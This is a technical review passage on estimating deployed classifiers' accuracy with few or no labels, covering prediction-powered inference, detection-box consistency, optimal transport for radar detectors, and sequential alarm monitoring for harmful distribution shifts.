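A hospital with several candidate classifiers can use all their outputs to help evaluate each one. *Evaluating multiple models using labeled and unlabeled data* (Shanmugam, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2025) treats the classifiers' scores for one case as a point. If the classifiers are reasonably good, cases of different classes form separate clusters. The unlabelled cases show the shapes of the clusters, and a few labelled ones show which class each cluster represents. The method then calculates how likely each unlabelled case is to belong to each class, draws labels at random with those probabilities, and scores every classifier against them.

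With 1,000 unlabelled cases and 20, 50 or 100 labelled ones, this method reduced the estimation error by a factor of 5.1 compared with using labels alone, and by 2.4 compared with the next best method. The error of a labelled average shrinks with the square root of the number of labels, so a factor of 5.1 would normally take 26 times as many labels. That conversion is rough because the reported gain also covers measures other than accuracy, such as calibration error, which are hard to estimate from 20 cases.

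The tests used hospital records, online comments, molecules and text, but no photographs. The method also lacks PPI's protection against bad scores. If all the classifiers mistake foxes in snow for deer, those foxes will lie in the deer cloud, and a few labels may not reveal the mistake. Shanmugam and colleagues assume that the labelled and unlabelled cases come from the same distribution, so old labels from another hospital would not be suitable.

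### When the classifier cannot be retrained

Most users have a finished classifier and can't retrain it on rotation prediction. The 2021 results don't cover their case, because every network was trained jointly on classification and rotation. The direct evidence on frozen features is the comparison in which rotation did worse than average confidence, so average confidence is the better first choice for a user who can see the class probabilities.

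Labels also help when the classifier is fixed, and prediction-powered inference (PPI) needs only the classifier's outputs. *AutoEval Done Right* (2024) used PPI to evaluate a ResNet-101 on ImageNet with 1,000 labelled and 50,000 unlabelled images, averaging the results over 250 random splits. Producing the automatic labels took nearly all the computing time, and computing the estimate from them took a few milliseconds.

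A user could also train a separate network to predict rotation and fit a line from its rotation accuracy to the fixed classifier's accuracy, since the two scores don't have to come from the same network. But this would lose any benefit from shared features, and no published work seems to have tested it.

Two recent applications estimate the performance of trained detectors, and neither uses a self-supervised task. In the first, the detector draws boxes around cars or pedestrians by proposing many overlapping boxes and keeping the most confident ones. *Automated Model Evaluation for Object Detection via Prediction Consistency and Reliability* (Yoo, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) uses the discarded boxes to judge the final ones. When the discarded boxes have high confidence and surround a confident final box, the detector has probably found a real object. When they closely match a final box with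 low confidence, the detector has probably proposed the same spot repeatedly even though no object is there.

Yoo and colleagues fitted a regression from these two signals to mean average precision (mAP), which scores from 0 to 100 how accurately a detector finds objects and places boxes around them. They fitted it on altered copies of all but one of their photograph collections and tested it on the unaltered originals of the remaining one. Averaged over four detectors and two sets of alterations, the RMSE was 4.61 points for vehicles (10 collections) and 3.57 for pedestrians (9 collections), compared with 6.94 and 6.03 for the best competing methods. These errors are not small, since the detectors' mAP on the corrupted vehicle sets ranged only from about 0 to 40.

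One set of alterations consisted of ten corruptions, such as noise and fog, which Yoo and colleagues consider more realistic. The other consisted of the seven alterations that Deng and colleagues had used. The first set gave worse estimates for all four detectors on both tasks. On vehicles, its average error was 5.69 points, compared with 3.54 for the second set.

The radar study used 71 groups of sea echoes, recorded hourly over three days by a radar on the Chinese coast. It trained eight detectors, each on one group, and estimated their error rates on each of the other 70. It made these estimates with optimal transport, which compares the detector's outputs with the class proportions in its training data. Rotation prediction would make no sense here, because the input is a sequence of 64 pulses.

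Suppose half the training echoes were targets, but in rough seas the detector labels every echo "no target" with 95% confidence. Average confidence gives an estimated error rate of 5%. The transport method has to match half of these answers to "target", with a mismatch of 0.95 each, and the rest to "no target", with a mismatch of 0.05 each, so its estimate is 50%. This is correct if half the echoes are still targets. But if the ships have left, the estimate is still 50% even though every answer is right. The method therefore depends on the class proportions staying roughly the same as in training.

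The table gives the average error in percentage points, weighted so that each range of true error rates counts equally.

| Method | Two classes | Five classes |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 32.17 | 38.28 |
| Difference of confidences | 31.45 | 35.11 |
| ATC | 27.09 | 31.41 |
| Optimal transport | 3.76 | 9.51 |
| Optimal transport with a threshold | 2.17 | 6.20 |

With a true error rate of 50%, labelling two echoes would give an average error of 25 points, so the confidence-based estimates were worth very little. Reaching an average error of 2.17 points by labelling would take roughly 120 labels at a true error rate of 10%, or 340 at 50%. However, the data suit the method, because the recordings come from one radar over three days and include two stationary steel buoys. A harbour where traffic varies from day to night would be a harder test.

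### Raising an alarm

Radar operators may only need to know when the detector has become bad enough to retrain, rather than its exact error rate. For that, the proxy only has to fall reliably past a threshold when accuracy does, whereas estimating the error rate requires a line relating the proxy to accuracy that has the right slope and height over the whole range of accuracies.

An inaccurate line still matters, though, when the drop in accuracy is close to the alarm threshold. On CIFAR-10.1, accuracy fell by about 6.6 points, but the estimate from the rotation line was a fall of 2.9. An alarm set to go off at an estimated drop of 5 points would have missed this drop. A threshold of 2 points would have caught it, but might also cause false alarms. Deng and colleagues don't report how often false or missed alarms occur, so their results don't show which threshold to choose.

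Repeated checks add another problem. If each weekly check has a 5% chance of a false alarm and the checks are independent, the chance of at least one in a year is 93%. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, limit the chance of ever raising a false alarm. They calculate an upper bound $U_0$ on the model's original error rate and, after each round $t$, a lower bound $L_t$ on its average error rate since deployment. The alarm goes off when

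$$L_t > U_0 + \epsilon,$$

where $\epsilon$ is the largest increase the user will tolerate. If $U_0$ is wrong with probability at most $\delta_S$, and the lower bounds are ever wrong with probability at most $\delta_T$, the chance of a false alarm over the whole deployment is at most $\delta_S + \delta_T$.

Zhang and colleagues get these bounds by using PPI to combine a few true labels in each round with automatic labels for the remaining data. The guarantee holds no matter how poor the automatic labels are, although poor ones can delay the alarm. Raising alarms without new labels requires assumptions about the model's calibration that are hard to check. In tests on image classification, language models and a telecommunications task, they report faster and more accurate monitoring than with existing methods, with and without labels.

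Their alarm can still be slow, because it tracks the average error rate since deployment. Suppose the error rate is 10% for 50 weeks and then jumps to 30%, and the user tolerates an increase of 5 points. Even if the user knew every week's error rate exactly, the average wouldn't pass 15% until 17 weeks after the jump. Restarting the average every few weeks would shorten the delay, but each restart adds another chance of a false alarm, so the user would have to set a stricter limit for each period.
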